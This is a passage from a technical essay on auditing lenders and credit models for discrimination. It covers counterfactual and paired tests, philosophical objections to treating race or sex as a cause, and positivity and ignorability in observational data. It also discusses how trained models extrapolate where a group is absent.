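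The paired test constructs the perfect Mike, whose file is identical to the complainant's except for the entry for A. Constructing a Vincent requires a causal model of how the attribute affects everything else in the file.

### The two comparators on simulated loan data

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) measured how much the choice of comparator matters, using 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women. Men's salaries averaged $100,000. The simulation lowered women's salaries by an average of $15,000 and also lowered their account balances. A fixed rule that did not use sex then approved anyone whose salary plus five times their account balance exceeded $225,000. It approved 53.5% of applicants overall, or about 61% of men and 39% of women.

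They compared three methods:

- Situation testing finds the k women and the k men whose finances are closest to the complainant's, and flags a case if the lender refused a larger share of the women.
- Counterfactual situation testing uses the same group of women, but looks for the k men closest to the complainant's simulated male version, with his higher salary and balance.
- The counterfactual fairness check flags a woman if the rule refuses her and approves her male version.

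The number of women flagged depended heavily on the method.

| Method | k = 15 | k = 50 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation testing | 55 (3.2%) | 84 (5%) | 204 (11.9%) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (16.8%) | 342 (20%) | 534 (31.2%) |
| Counterfactual fairness check | 376 (22%) | 376 (22%) | 376 (22%) |

A paired test would have flagged nobody, because the rule does not use sex. Ordinary situation testing also aims to hold finances equal, but it found 55 cases. These must come from imperfect matching, because two people with identical finances always get the same decision under this rule. In those 55 cases, the matched women had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, just below the cutoff, while the matched men had $96,182 and $26,347, just above it. With larger groups, the matches get worse and the number of cases rises.

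The 376 cases, by contrast, are women whom the rule refused but would have approved with the finances that the simulation gives their male versions. They make up more than a third of all the women refused. The simulation reduced women's salaries and balances, and without that penalty the count would have been zero. Alvarez and Ruggieri knew the equations because they had written them. For a real lender, they say, the causal model represents an agreed view of the problem, which may not be correct.

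Adjusting an applicant's finances also does not always change the decision. One of the paper's examples is a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of about $7,000. Her male version has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852, which comes to about $120,000 under the rule, so he is also far from the cutoff.

In a variant that adds the woman and her male version to their groups, the counterfactual method flagged 420 women at k = 15. These included all 376 from the fairness check and 44 more whose own decision would have stayed the same. Alvarez and Ruggieri argue that such cases matter because courts want evidence of a pattern, and one comparison might not be representative. Comparing neighbors can supply that evidence, but because this rule is fixed, it adds nothing to what we know about the woman's own case.

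The adjusted comparison can find fewer cases than the ordinary one. Alvarez and Ruggieri also applied both forms of situation testing to records of 21,790 US law school applicants, using an admission rule they devised. With groups of 25, the adjusted version found 296 cases based on race, compared with 40 for the ordinary version. For gender, it found 106, compared with 117.

### Is discrimination an effect of the attribute?

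The usual argument for the paired test has three premises, each open to dispute: that discrimination is an effect of the protected attribute, that we find this effect by changing the attribute alone, and that such a change is possible.

To support the premise that discrimination is an effect, Pearl cites the sentence from Carson v. Bethlehem Steel about "everything else" being the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, objects that an effect is not enough. If a decision-maker turned away people with freckles, the freckles would cause the refusals. We might call the policy irrational or mean, but we would not see it as the same kind of wrong as turning away Black people. To explain the difference, we have to describe the group's position in society and say why it is wrong to add to the group's disadvantages.

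Kohler-Hausmann also cites the lawsuit over admissions to Harvard. The plaintiffs' expert described an Asian-American applicant with a 25% chance of admission, and calculated that the chance would be above 36% if Harvard treated him as white and above 95% if it treated him as African American. She argues that people can accept these numbers and still disagree about whether the policy wrongs him.

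Lending law answers part of this objection, because legislators have already decided which attributes to protect, including sex and race but not freckles. A tester who finds that a model responds to sex does not have to work out from first principles why sex matters. But the list of protected attributes does not settle whether every response to one of them is wrongful.

A changed outcome may not be necessary for discrimination, either. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann point out that US employment law also prohibits practices in which sex was a "motivating factor" alongside others. The 5 points for men are a factor in how the model scores the woman earning $46,000, even though the lender would have refused her without them.

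### Does changing the attribute alone find the effect?

Changing A alone measures the direct effect and excludes everything that happened before the file reached the model. One defense of this limit is that a lender should answer for its own conduct and not for the labor market. In *Timing Is Everything*, the statistician Greiner suggests counting the decision-maker's influence from the moment they first perceive the applicant's race or sex. The analyst can hold fixed what was settled before that moment, but what came afterwards may already be a result of the perception.

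Kohler-Hausmann shows how much can depend on when a control variable is observed. In a 2015 case about traffic policing in Alamance County, North Carolina, the government's expert analyzed 20,059 forms that deputies filled in after stopping drivers, to see whether Latino drivers fared worse. The judge wanted the analysis to control for more differences between drivers, including how they behaved towards the police. But the deputies observed that behavior after seeing the driver, whose ethnicity could have affected both how the deputies acted and what they wrote down. Holding these entries fixed could hide the unequal treatment the analysis was meant to detect.

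Credit files have the same problem. In the FDIC's example of two couples applying for car loans, the lender helped only the non-minority couple correct a mistake in their credit report. If a model later scored both files, a paired test on the minority couple's file would hold the uncorrected mistake fixed. The test might find no flip, even though the mistake remained in the file because the lender had treated the couples differently. A tester can reduce this risk by separating what the applicant supplied from what the lender's staff wrote, and examining the staff's entries as outcomes.

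### Is it possible to change race or sex alone?

Statisticians have an old objection to treating race as a cause, which is that nobody can assign a person a different race halfway through life. Paul Holland and Donald Rubin summed it up in the slogan "No causation without manipulation". Kohler-Hausmann regards this as a practical problem that researchers can get around. In the television sketch that gives her article its title, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup and gets a $50,000 bank loan without collateral, credit history or identification.

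Her own objection is that "race alone" does not exist. She holds the constructivist view that racial categories in the United States came out of slavery, segregation, immigration law and other institutions. Part of being Black there is occupying the social position those institutions created. To imagine a white man who differs from a Black man only in race, we have to reduce race to skin color or some other visible sign. Without its social meaning, skin color would be like freckles, and there would be no special reason to forbid lenders from considering it. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, describes the same complaint about Pearl's use of the Carson sentence.

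Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extend the argument to sex and state it in terms of causal graphs. A graph with an arrow from sex to income assumes modularity, meaning that we can change one arrow without changing the other arrows or what any node means. This assumption is reasonable if sex and income are separate things and one influences the other, but it fails if income patterns are part of what it means to be a woman in a given society. The relation is then constitutive rather than causal, like that between hydrogen and water.

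They use religion to explain the difference. Suppose every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead of Mass on Sundays. A causal graph would show Catholicism unchanged and one of its effects set to a new value. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so the change would alter Catholicism itself. Similarly, if women and men had the same careers and pay, "woman" would mean something different, and we cannot assume that lenders would react to it as they do now.

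Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is about categories across a society. They accept that individuals vary, and that a Catholic can skip Mass and still be a Catholic. Likewise, a lender may well receive applications from a man and a woman who each earn $46,000. But they deny that the difference in how the lender treats the two applicants measures the effect of sex with everything else removed.

Alvarez and Ruggieri think that critics of counterfactual reasoning overlook methods like theirs, in which income changes along with sex. Their method answers the complaint that an all-else-equal comparison ignores how being a woman has disadvantaged the applicant. But it doesn't answer the constitutive objection, because it still represents sex as a separate node, changes it and calculates the consequences. If pay is part of what sex means, the objection applies equally to a comparator earning $52,000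 and one earning $46,000. Alvarez and Ruggieri also reply, more practically, that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative to the counterfactual model and that they know of no better framework for testing.

### Perceptions and components

Two replies try to keep causal analysis by changing what the analyst manipulates. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceptions of race or sex instead of the traits themselves. The subject of the experiment is then the decision-maker, who receives one signal or the other at a definite moment, and nothing in the applicant's life has to change.

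Kohler-Hausmann explains that this reply works only if the signal produces the same idea of "Black" or "white" in every decision-maker, how the decision-maker came by that idea doesn't matter, and what one decision-maker sees doesn't affect another's choice. She doubts that people perceive neutral credentials with a race added on top. If a Black and a white job applicant both list a high school diploma, an employer who knows about segregated schools may read the two diplomas differently. The employer is then not comparing two people who seem identical apart from race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) develop this answer in *What is perceived when race is perceived*, arguing that perceptions of race and of other relevant features often partly constitute each other.

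Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, separate race into elements such as name, neighborhood and dialect. A researcher may be unable to change a person's race, but can change one of these elements and measure its effect. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this assumes each element would have the same effect outside the bundle. A name may matter to an employer only because of what else it brings to mind.

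### What remains when the attribute is a data field

A credit model fits both replies much better than a human decision-maker does. The tester can change the sex entry without changing the others. Every run uses the same code for "female", and one run doesn't affect another unless someone has programmed it to. These conditions are doubtful for employers reading résumés, but they hold by design for a fixed formula. The tester can also change components one at a time, such as the sex code in one run and the postcode in another, if the file stores them separately.

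The paired test can measure even the problem of the two diplomas. Suppose a model gives men 2 points for every $1,000 of income and women 1.9 points, so the same salary counts for less in a woman's file. A woman earning $52,000 scores 98.8, a man with the same income scores 104, and the test records a flip. With a human reader, we would have to guess how the applicant's sex affected their interpretation of the income. Here the difference in weights is part of f, so running the model once for each sex includes it in the direct effect.

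The objection therefore does not refute the claim that the entry caused the change in the output. But we cannot conclude that being a woman, apart from everything else about the applicant, caused the refusal. The entry for sex is easy to isolate in the file, but the weight that a model learns for it may reflect career breaks, part-time work or how earlier lenders treated women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say we cannot separate these kinds of social difference from sex.

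On Kohler-Hausmann's account, the result can still be evidence of discrimination. She accepts that audit studies can provide such evidence, because most people agree that applicants with the credentials in those studies deserve the same treatment whatever their race. Most people would probably say the same about two loan applicants with equal incomes, debts and repayment records. They are less likely to agree about some other features, such as career breaks. If a model deducts points for a break, a man with the same break loses the same points, so the pair shows no flip. Whether the deduction is fair to women depends partly on why they take more breaks, and the man's copy of the file doesn't show why.

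## Coverage needed to infer discrimination from lending records

An auditor often cannot run the system that made a lender's decisions. The lender may not give access, and if loan officers made the decisions, there is no program to run. The auditor instead has a table of past applications, with each applicant's protected attribute A, other features X and decision Y. From here on, Y is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval.

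The auditor therefore has to compare applicants from different groups who have similar files. That comparison gives the right answer on average if three conditions hold.

### From recorded decisions to causal effects

Let Y(a) be the decision the lender would have made on an application if it had taken the applicant to belong to group a, with the other features as recorded. Every application has a Y(a) for each group, but the records reveal only one of them. The conditions are:

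- Consistency: if A = a, then Y = Y(a). The decision on a white applicant's file is the one the lender makes when it takes the applicant to be white. This fails if the race in the records is not the race the loan officer perceived.
- Ignorability: Y(a) ⊥ A | X. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Black and white applicants with the same recorded features would have the same refusal rate if the lender took them all to belong to the same group.
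- Positivity: P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs among the applicants the auditor wants to describe.

The causal quantity then turns into an ordinary refusal rate in three steps:

E[Y | do(A = a), X = x] = E[Y(a) | X = x]

= E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x]

= E[Y | A = a, X = x]

The first line only changes the notation. Setting A to a produces the decision Y(a) and doesn't change X, because the applicant's features were settled before the lender read the file. The second line assumes ignorability, meaning that actual group membership gives no further information about Y(a), so we can average over only the members of group a. It also assumes positivity, because there must be members of group a to average over. The third line uses consistency to replace Y(a) with the recorded decision.

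Suppose a lender refused 12% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants with a particular set of finances. Under the three conditions, being taken for Black rather than white raises the refusal rate by 4 percentage points for people with those finances. To get an average effect, the auditor repeats the calculation for every set of finances x and weights each result by how common that x is. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) derive this averaged form in *Positivity*.

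### Where a group never occurs

The refusal rate for people in group a with features x is the probability of being in group a, having features x and being refused, divided by the probability of being in group a with features x. If no one in group a ever has features x, this is 0/0, and E[Y | A = a, X = x] is undefined. Methods that reweight the data have the same problem because they divide by the probability of belonging to group a given x, as Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) point out in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*.

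The causal quantity on the left of the derivation still has a value, because the lender would have made some decision on such an application. But two lenders could be alike except that one would approve every Black applicant earning over $300,000 and the other would refuse them all. If neither has ever received such an application, their records are identical, so no statistical method can tell them apart, however many records there are. In causal inference terms, the effect is not identifiable.

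### The direction of the comparison

Not every comparison needs both groups everywhere. Suppose the auditor wants to know how protected applicants would have fared if the lender had taken them for members of the reference group, which is the usual direction of the paired test. With A = 1 for the protected group, the average effect is:

E[Y | A = 1] − Σₓ E[Y | A = a₀, X = x] × P(X = x | A = 1)

The first term is the protected group's refusal rate. The second averages the reference group's refusal rate over x, weighting each x by the share of protected applicants who have those features. The weight is zero where there are no protected applicants, so the auditor needs reference applicants at every x that has protected applicants, but not elsewhere.

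The ignorability assumption is also weaker, because only Y(a₀) has to be independent of actual group membership. Zivich and colleagues list this "effect in the treated" among the standard ways to relax positivity.

If the auditor instead asks how reference applicants would have fared as members of the protected group, there must be protected applicants wherever there are reference ones. An average over all applicants combines the two questions, so it needs both groups wherever there are applicants. The protected group is often much smaller than the reference group in lending data, which makes the first comparison the easiest to support.

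### How much one uncovered region matters

A hypothetical lender's applicants fall into three regions, which are groups of people with similar finances. The gap is the protected group's refusal rate minus the reference group's.

| Region | Share of all applicants | Protected share of the region | Gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 4 points |
| 2 | 30% | 50% | 2 points |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | Unknown |

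In the third region, the lender refuses 5% of reference applicants. It might have refused no protected applicants there, or all of them, so the gap could be anything from −5 to 95 points. The average gap over all applicants then lies between two extremes:

lowest = 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × (−5) = 1.6 points

highest = 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 95 = 21.6 points

The interval is 20 points wide because the uncovered region holds 20% of applicants. More generally, *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) derives bounds whose width is proportional to the size of the group without overlap, so they are useful when that group is small. Here even the lowest value is above zero, so the auditor can conclude, without knowing anything about the third region, that the lender treats the protected group worse on average. If the gaps in the first two regions had been 1 point each, the lowest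 value would have been −0.2 points, and the auditor could not have drawn that conclusion.

The effect on protected applicants alone has no such uncertainty, because none of them are in the empty region. Of every 100 applicants, 25 are protected, with 10 in the first region and 15 in the second, so their average gap is (10 × 4 + 15 × 2)/25 = 2.8 points. For the 75 reference applicants, the same records allow an average gap anywhere from 1.2 to about 27.9 points, because that average depends mostly on the unknown gap in the empty region.

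An auditor who wants a single number for both groups together can drop the third region and report the average gap in the other two, which is 2.6/0.8 = 3.25 points. That average describes 80% of the applicants and may be wrong for the rest. The auditor can instead assume that the gap in the third region lies between 0 and 10 points, which puts the overall gap between 2.6 and 4.6 points. This interval is much narrower than the one without the assumption, but the narrowing comes entirely from the assumption. All these figures are based on the assumptions that the recorded rates are exact and that ignorability holds. Sampling error would widen the bounds, and a failure of ignorability could put the true value outside them.

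### Structural gaps and small samples

Lending records may lack members of a group with a particular credit profile because no member can have that profile, or because the records happen to include none who do. For example, no applicant under 25 has a 20-year credit history, so collecting more records will not fill that gap. The auditor has to restrict the comparison to credit histories that both age groups can have, or settle for bounds on the effect of age.

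A chance gap occurs when a sample happens to include no one from a group that is present in the population. If 5% of the potential applicants in a region are Black, a sample of 10 applicants has a 60% chance of including no Black applicants. With 100 applicants, the chance falls to 0.6%. Zivich and colleagues describe structural gaps as a problem of identifiability and chance gaps as a problem of estimability, because data on the full population would fill a chance gap.

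An auditor often cannot tell from the records alone which kind of gap it is. Zivich and colleagues give an example with 246 people, in which all 15 people with one combination of features took some action. Perhaps nobody with those features can avoid the action, or perhaps 1% do avoid it and the sample included none of them. At 1%, the chance of finding nobody among 15 people is 86%, so this result would be likely, although the paper calls the analyst "unlucky" in that case. An auditor needs outside knowledge, such as a lender's eligibility rules, to decide whether more data would help.

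More data only partly solves the coverage problem when features take many values. If X includes income to the nearest dollar, nearly every applicant is the only one with their exact features. The auditor then has to sort incomes into bands or fit a statistical model. With bands, the compared applicants no longer have identical features, and small differences between them can look like discrimination, as in the 55 cases that ordinary situation testing flagged in Alvarez and Ruggieri's simulation.

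A model fills empty cells by assuming how they relate to the cells that contain data. To estimate how likely each of their 246 people was to take the action, Zivich and colleagues considered a logistic regression in which the effects of the two features add up. It gives a usable probability even for the combination of features where everyone acted. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gives similar results if each end point of a tree must contain at least 10 people. If the analyst lowers the minimum to five, the forest can estimate from the same data that one of the two options never occurs for that combination, and the calculation again divides by zero.

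Auditors can search for poorly covered subgroups before estimating anything. Chatton and colleagues use decision trees that split people by one or more features and report every subgroup in which a group's share falls below a threshold. One threshold they use is 5/(√n × ln n), where n is the number of records and ln is the natural logarithm, which is about 0.5% for 10,000 applications. The output describes each subgroup in words, such as "aged 25 to 30 with a low family income", so someone who knows the lender can judge whether the gap is structural.

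### Omitted features

Ignorability fails when the lender acts on information that the auditor lacks and that differs between groups. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of payment history. If loan officers consider it, it correlates with race, and the auditor's data omit it, a fair lender can appear to discriminate. Omitting a feature that favors the protected group can also hide discrimination.

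Recording more features can help, but it makes positivity harder to satisfy. Ten yes-or-no features divide applicants into 1,024 cells. Adding neighborhood may remove one source of bias, but in a segregated city it may also leave many cells with applicants of only one race.

The people in a lender's files are also already a selected group. In the CFPB's matched-pair tests, bank staff gave Black testers less encouragement to apply, so Black people who applied anyway may differ from those who gave up. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) shows that such earlier discrimination does not necessarily prevent researchers from estimating later discrimination. In its example, police officers decide whom to arrest, and prosecutors then read the case file and decide whom to charge. The researcher has no data on people the police let go.

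Their solution is to ask only about the second decision, among the people who reached it. The attribute A is then race as the prosecutor perceives it, and the case file was complete before that perception began. The condition they need is subset ignorability:

Y(a) ⊥ A | X, among those who reached the second stage

If positivity holds in the same subset, the same three-step derivation applies. The researcher sorts the cases by X, finds the racial gap in charging within each set, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its set. In lending, the auditor therefore doesn't need to know why some people never applied. It is enough to have all the information, apart from race, that the underwriter used to decide on those who did.

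Gaebler and colleagues tested this with simulated arrests, using 10,000 datasets for each of 25 combinations of discrimination by police and prosecutors. When the analysis included everything the prosecutors used, the estimates were correct on average, even with heavy discrimination in the arrests. When it left out the officers' reports, it underestimated discrimination by prosecutors. The error was small. Where the true effect was 20 points, the simulation's settings imply an estimate 1.6 to 2.2 points too low. But each dataset covered 100,000 people, so the 95% confidence intervals were narrow and contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias, so it can make an auditor more confident in a wrong estimate.

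The records can be used to test positivity but not ignorability. In 25,918 felony arrests, Gaebler and colleagues found good overlap between Black and white cases. They estimated that prosecutors charged Black people at a rate 0.8 percentage points lower than similar white people, with an interval from −1.8 to 0.2. Their sensitivity analysis found that a missing factor as informative as the alleged offense could reverse the sign of this estimate, and one as informative as all the other recorded features combined could turn it into an effect of more than 13 points. The near-zero estimate therefore depends heavily on the judgment that no factor this important is missing.

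### Features that already contain discrimination

Adding a feature can also cause an error, which Jung and colleagues call included-variable bias. Their clearest example is redlining, the historical practice of denying mortgages to people in minority neighborhoods. An auditor who compared only applicants from the same neighborhood would find no racial gap, because the neighborhood was the means of discrimination.

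Whether such a feature belongs in the comparison depends on whose conduct the auditor is examining. Suppose a loan officer marks 20% of Black applicants' files and 10% of white applicants' files as incomplete, although the paperwork is equally good. An underwriter then refuses half the files marked incomplete and 10% of the others, without regard to race. The lender therefore refuses 18% of Black applicants and 14% of white applicants. If the auditor compares files with the same status, the gap is zero, which is correct for the underwriter. If the auditor ignores the mark, the gap is 4 percentage points, which is correct for the lender as a whole. Subset ignorability justifies the first comparison, but the lender could not use that comparison to clear the loan officer.

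Jung and colleagues propose a middle course for disparate-impact cases. The auditor first uses every recorded feature to estimate each applicant's risk of default, then compares refusal rates between groups at equal risk. A postcode, for example, affects the comparison only to the extent that it predicts default. They tested the method on 2.2 million police stops in New York City, using the chance that a person was carrying a weapon in place of default risk. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated chance, and the gaps were much larger than in a regression that controlled for every recorded feature. Police find weapons only on people they search, just as a lender sees defaults only on loans it grants, so in both settings the analyst must estimate everyone else's risk from those cases.

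### A decomposition of mortgage refusals in New York

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) tries to separate direct discrimination from the effect of unequal finances, using public records that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The records cover 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders refused 9.5% of the white applicants and 17.0% of the Black applicants, a raw gap of 7.5 percentage points.

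After adjusting for neighborhood, Rajamanickam puts the gap at 7.9 points and divides it into 1.9 points of direct effect, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.6, and 6.1 points of indirect effect through finances, with an interval from 4.1 to 8.0. (The parts exceed the total because of rounding.) The financial measures are the debt-to-income ratio, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, income and credit score. Write m for these finances and w for the neighborhood's income level and minority share. With sums over all m and w, the formulas are:

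direct = Σ [E(Y | Black, m, w) − E(Y | white, m, w)] × P(m | white, w) × P(w)

indirect = Σ E(Y | Black, m, w) × [P(m | Black, w) − P(m | white, w)] × P(w)

The direct part compares refusal rates for Black and white applicants when both groups are assigned the finances of white applicants. The indirect part keeps race fixed and changes the finances from white applicants' to Black applicants'. Statisticians call these interventional effects because each person is assigned finances drawn at random from a group instead of the finances he or she would have had.

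#### The missing coverage condition

Rajamanickam's positivity condition, 0 < P(A = 1 | W) < 1, requires applicants of both races in every type of neighborhood. But the direct effect contains E(Y | Black, m, w) for every value m of white applicants' finances, so each type of neighborhood must also have Black applicants across the whole range of white applicants' finances there. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) lists this as a separate requirement for interventional effects and warns that it may often fail.

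White applicants in the New York data had an average income of $204,500, compared with $143,600 for Black applicants. Sorting each of the four financial measures and two neighborhood measures into five bands gives 15,625 combinations, more than twice the number of Black applicants. The main estimates also use a sample of only 30,000 applications, which would include about 2,260 Black applicants if it kept the original proportions. White applicants will not fill every combination either, but where a combination has White applicants and no Black applicants, the Black refusal rate in the formula has to come from a fitted model. Most of these gaps are probably due to the sample size, since a Black applicant can have a high income. More data would therefore help, but the published interval does not account for the possibility that the model is wrong for those combinations.

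Reversing the comparison would make the problem much smaller. Averaging the racial gap over Black applicants' finances requires white applicants with similar finances, and the data contain 12 white applicants for every Black one. It would also estimate how lenders would have treated these Black applicants if they had been white, which is closer to the question the paired test answers. Chatton and colleagues recommend choosing between the two versions by their coverage. They studied 6,224 students, 1,175 of whom had experienced violence as children, to see whether religious involvement linked that violence to later violence towards partners. They preferred the version with adequate coverage in every subgroup because the other lacked it in several.

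#### A hidden common cause

The paper says its method allows for unmeasured causes of both finances and the lender's decision, such as inherited wealth, but its proof does not support this. The proof starts with the refusal rate that all Black applicants in a neighborhood would have if their finances were set to m, and replaces it with the refusal rate of those whose finances actually are m. The paper justifies this step by consistency and positivity, but the step also requires that Black applicants with finances m do not differ from other Black applicants in unrecorded ways that matter to lenders.

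An invented example shows what can go wrong. A lender receives 200 white and 200 Black applications from one neighborhood, and half the people in each group have family wealth that the records omit. The lender refuses 40% of the applicants without family wealth and nobody else, whatever their race or debts. Among white applicants, 60% of those without family wealth and 20% of those with it have high debts. Among Black applicants, the figures are 80% and 40%. The refusals are then:

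| | White applicants refused | Black applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| High debts | 24 of 80 (30.0%) | 32 of 120 (26.7%) |
| Low debts | 16 of 120 (13.3%) | 8 of 80 (10.0%) |

All the conditions that Rajamanickam states for the formulas hold here. Neither race nor debts affect the decision, so the direct and indirect effects should both be zero. Yet the formulas give a direct effect of −3.3 points, as if lenders favored Black applicants, and an indirect effect of +3.3 points through debts. This happens because a white applicant with high debts is more likely to lack family wealth than a Black applicant with high debts. With other numbers, the bias could have the opposite sign. If Black applicants have less family wealth than white applicants with the same recorded finances, a lender's response to wealth will look like a response to race.

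Standard theory assumes that this situation does not occur. Nguyen and colleagues and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025) require that no unmeasured factor affect both the mediator (here, finances) and the outcome. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* attaches the same condition to the formula that Rajamanickam uses. Interventional effects relax an older restriction by allowing a common cause of mediator and outcome that the exposure itself influences, as Hejazi, van der Laan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Nonparametric causal mediation analysis for stochastic interventional (in)direct effects*. But their analysis uses recorded values of that cause. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) notes that the effects remain interpretable when the cause is unmeasured. However,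 the usual formula will not recover them in that case.

Rajamanickam also calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. The argument is that if worse finances never make a refusal less likely, one of the two refusal rates in the natural direct effect is at least as high as its interventional counterpart. But a direct effect is the difference between the two rates, and the same reasoning would raise both, so the bound does not follow even if the interventional effect is correct.

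The paper includes a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured factors linked to both race and refusal. A factor that raised the risk of refusal by 68%, and had an equally strong link to race, could reduce the direct estimate to zero. For the lower end of the interval, 0.1 points, the same formula gives only about 11%. Adjusting for an omitted factor with modest links to both, such as savings or employment history, could therefore leave no statistically significant direct effect.

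#### Neighborhoods and reconstructed credit scores

The direct estimate also assumes that neighborhood comes before race in the causal order. On average, minorities made up 57.7% of residents in the areas where Black applicants were buying, compared with 27.2% for white applicants. Rajamanickam acknowledges that past racial sorting may have produced this difference, and says that treating neighborhood as a mediator instead would raise the indirect effect and lower the direct one. If lenders penalize minority neighborhoods, neither of the current estimates measures that penalty, because both compare applicants within similar neighborhoods.

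The credit scores are a more serious problem because they are reconstructed. Rajamanickam infers them from the interest rate for approved loans and from the lender's stated reason for refusal for rejected applications. The lender produced both while deciding on the application or pricing the loan. If a lender charges Black borrowers more than equally creditworthy white borrowers, the method gives the Black borrowers lower scores, and the overcharging then looks like a difference in finances. For refused applicants, the score partly reflects the refusal it is supposed to explain.

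Rajamanickam describes this as classical measurement error that probably makes the indirect effect look too small. But this error depends on the outcome, unlike classical error, which is random noise unrelated to it, so it could bias the estimate in either direction. It also affects the direct effect, not just the 1.6 points that the paper attributes to credit scores, because the direct effect comes from comparing applicants with equal reconstructed scores. An auditor with access to the lenders' files could replace the reconstructed scores with the ones underwriters saw.

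## Coverage and what a trained model does where one group is missing

An auditor who can run a lender's model can compute both outputs of the paired test exactly, even where the lender's data lack coverage. If the lender has never had a high-income applicant from the protected group, its records cannot show how it would treat one, but the model will still return a decision for any such file the auditor enters.

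Both outputs are facts about the model, and a real applicant with the same file would get the same decision. But if the training data contain nobody like that applicant, the output depends on how the learning method fills gaps, not on how the lender treated such people in the past or how they repaid.

### An assumption the test does not use

Fu and colleagues compare a deep model's outputs before and after an intervention. One of their three assumptions is overlap, which they write as 0 < Pr(do(a → a′) | f, other features) < 1 and say makes the do-operator valid and feasible. Read literally, this restricts the probability that the tester changes the attribute, but the tester runs every file through the model both ways, so the change is not random. Fu and colleagues also never use the assumption in their proofs, where they treat the outputs as random samples and apply standard results about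 the distance between two distributions.

Some of the paper's broader claims need data coverage. The paper describes causal fairness analysis as a test of whether a sensitive attribute affects an outcome, and gives race and crime rates as an example. Answering such a question about people requires data on comparable members of each group, so running a model cannot settle it. Fu and colleagues also present their method as an answer to sparse data, in which many combinations of attributes have too few examples, but comparing outputs more carefully does not add training examples.

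Sparse coverage could matter in the credit experiment, which uses records of 32,581 borrowers and tests the ages 23 and 30 and the groups over 40 and over 50. Since 30 is the third quartile, about three-quarters of the borrowers are 30 or younger. The test can correctly show that a model responds to being over 50, even if the model learned from few borrowers of that age.

### Three models trained on the same records

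Suppose a lender's past decisions had these refusal rates:

| | Reference group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Middle income | 20% | 30% |
| High income | 5% | No applicants |

Three developers train models on these records to predict refusals. The first uses a decision tree that splits applicants by income and then, where possible, by group. The high-income branch contains only reference applicants, so the tree cannot split it by group and predicts a 5% chance of refusal for everyone with a high income.

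The second developer's tree splits by group first. Its protected branch contains only middle-income applicants, so it cannot split by income. It predicts 30% for every protected applicant, including one with a high income.

The third developer uses a logistic regression in which the effects of income and group add on the log-odds scale, so group membership multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor at every income. At middle incomes, the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for the reference group and 0.30/0.70 = 0.429 for the protected group, so the factor is 1.714. High-income reference applicants have odds of 0.05/0.95 = 0.0526. Multiplying by 1.714 gives odds of 0.0902 for high-income protected applicants, so the model predicts a refusal probability of 8.3% for them.

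For a high-income protected applicant, the paired test therefore gives three different answers:

| Model | As recorded | At a₀ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, income first | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| Tree, group first | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| Additive logistic regression | 8.3% | 5% | 3.3 points |

If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted rate above 25%, only the second model produces a flip. All three models reproduce the three known refusal rates exactly, so checking them against more applicants from the same population would not show which to believe. A fourth developer could assume that group membership adds 10 percentage points at every income, and the resulting model would also fit the records but predict 15%.

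The order of a tree's splits can depend on how many reference applicants have high incomes, even if the lender's treatment of the protected group doesn't change. Many programs choose the split that most reduces Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are within each branch. Suppose there are 900 reference applicants and 400 protected ones, and the refusal rates are fixed. If 400 of the reference applicants have high incomes, the program splits by income first and the gap is zero. If only 100 do, it splits by group first and the gap is 25 points.

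In this example, the unsupported prediction is the one for the file as recorded, which the lender will use to make a real decision when a high-income protected applicant applies. A tester who runs only the protected applicants from the training data has the opposite problem. Those applicants' recorded files each have at least one matching training example, and any missing examples are of reference applicants with the same finances.

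### How learning methods fill gaps

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) examines tools that change one input to a model, leave the others alone and measure how the predictions change. The paired test does the same with A. When features are related, this can produce files unlike any in the data. For example, if a model includes gender and pregnancy, such a tool would test the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

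One of their simulations has two features, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ has no effect. They trained random forests on 200 points each. Near the data, the predictions correctly followed x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also changed with x₂. A tree has almost no training data in such a corner, so it predicts the average outcome from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature it split on. A forest averages many trees of both kinds. In the lending example, a forest made up equally of the two trees would predict 17.5% for the high-income protected applicant, a rate that no group in the records has.

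Neural networks behaved differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on the same kind of data and found that the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. Retraining a network could therefore create or remove flips in a region with no data without changing its overall accuracy much.

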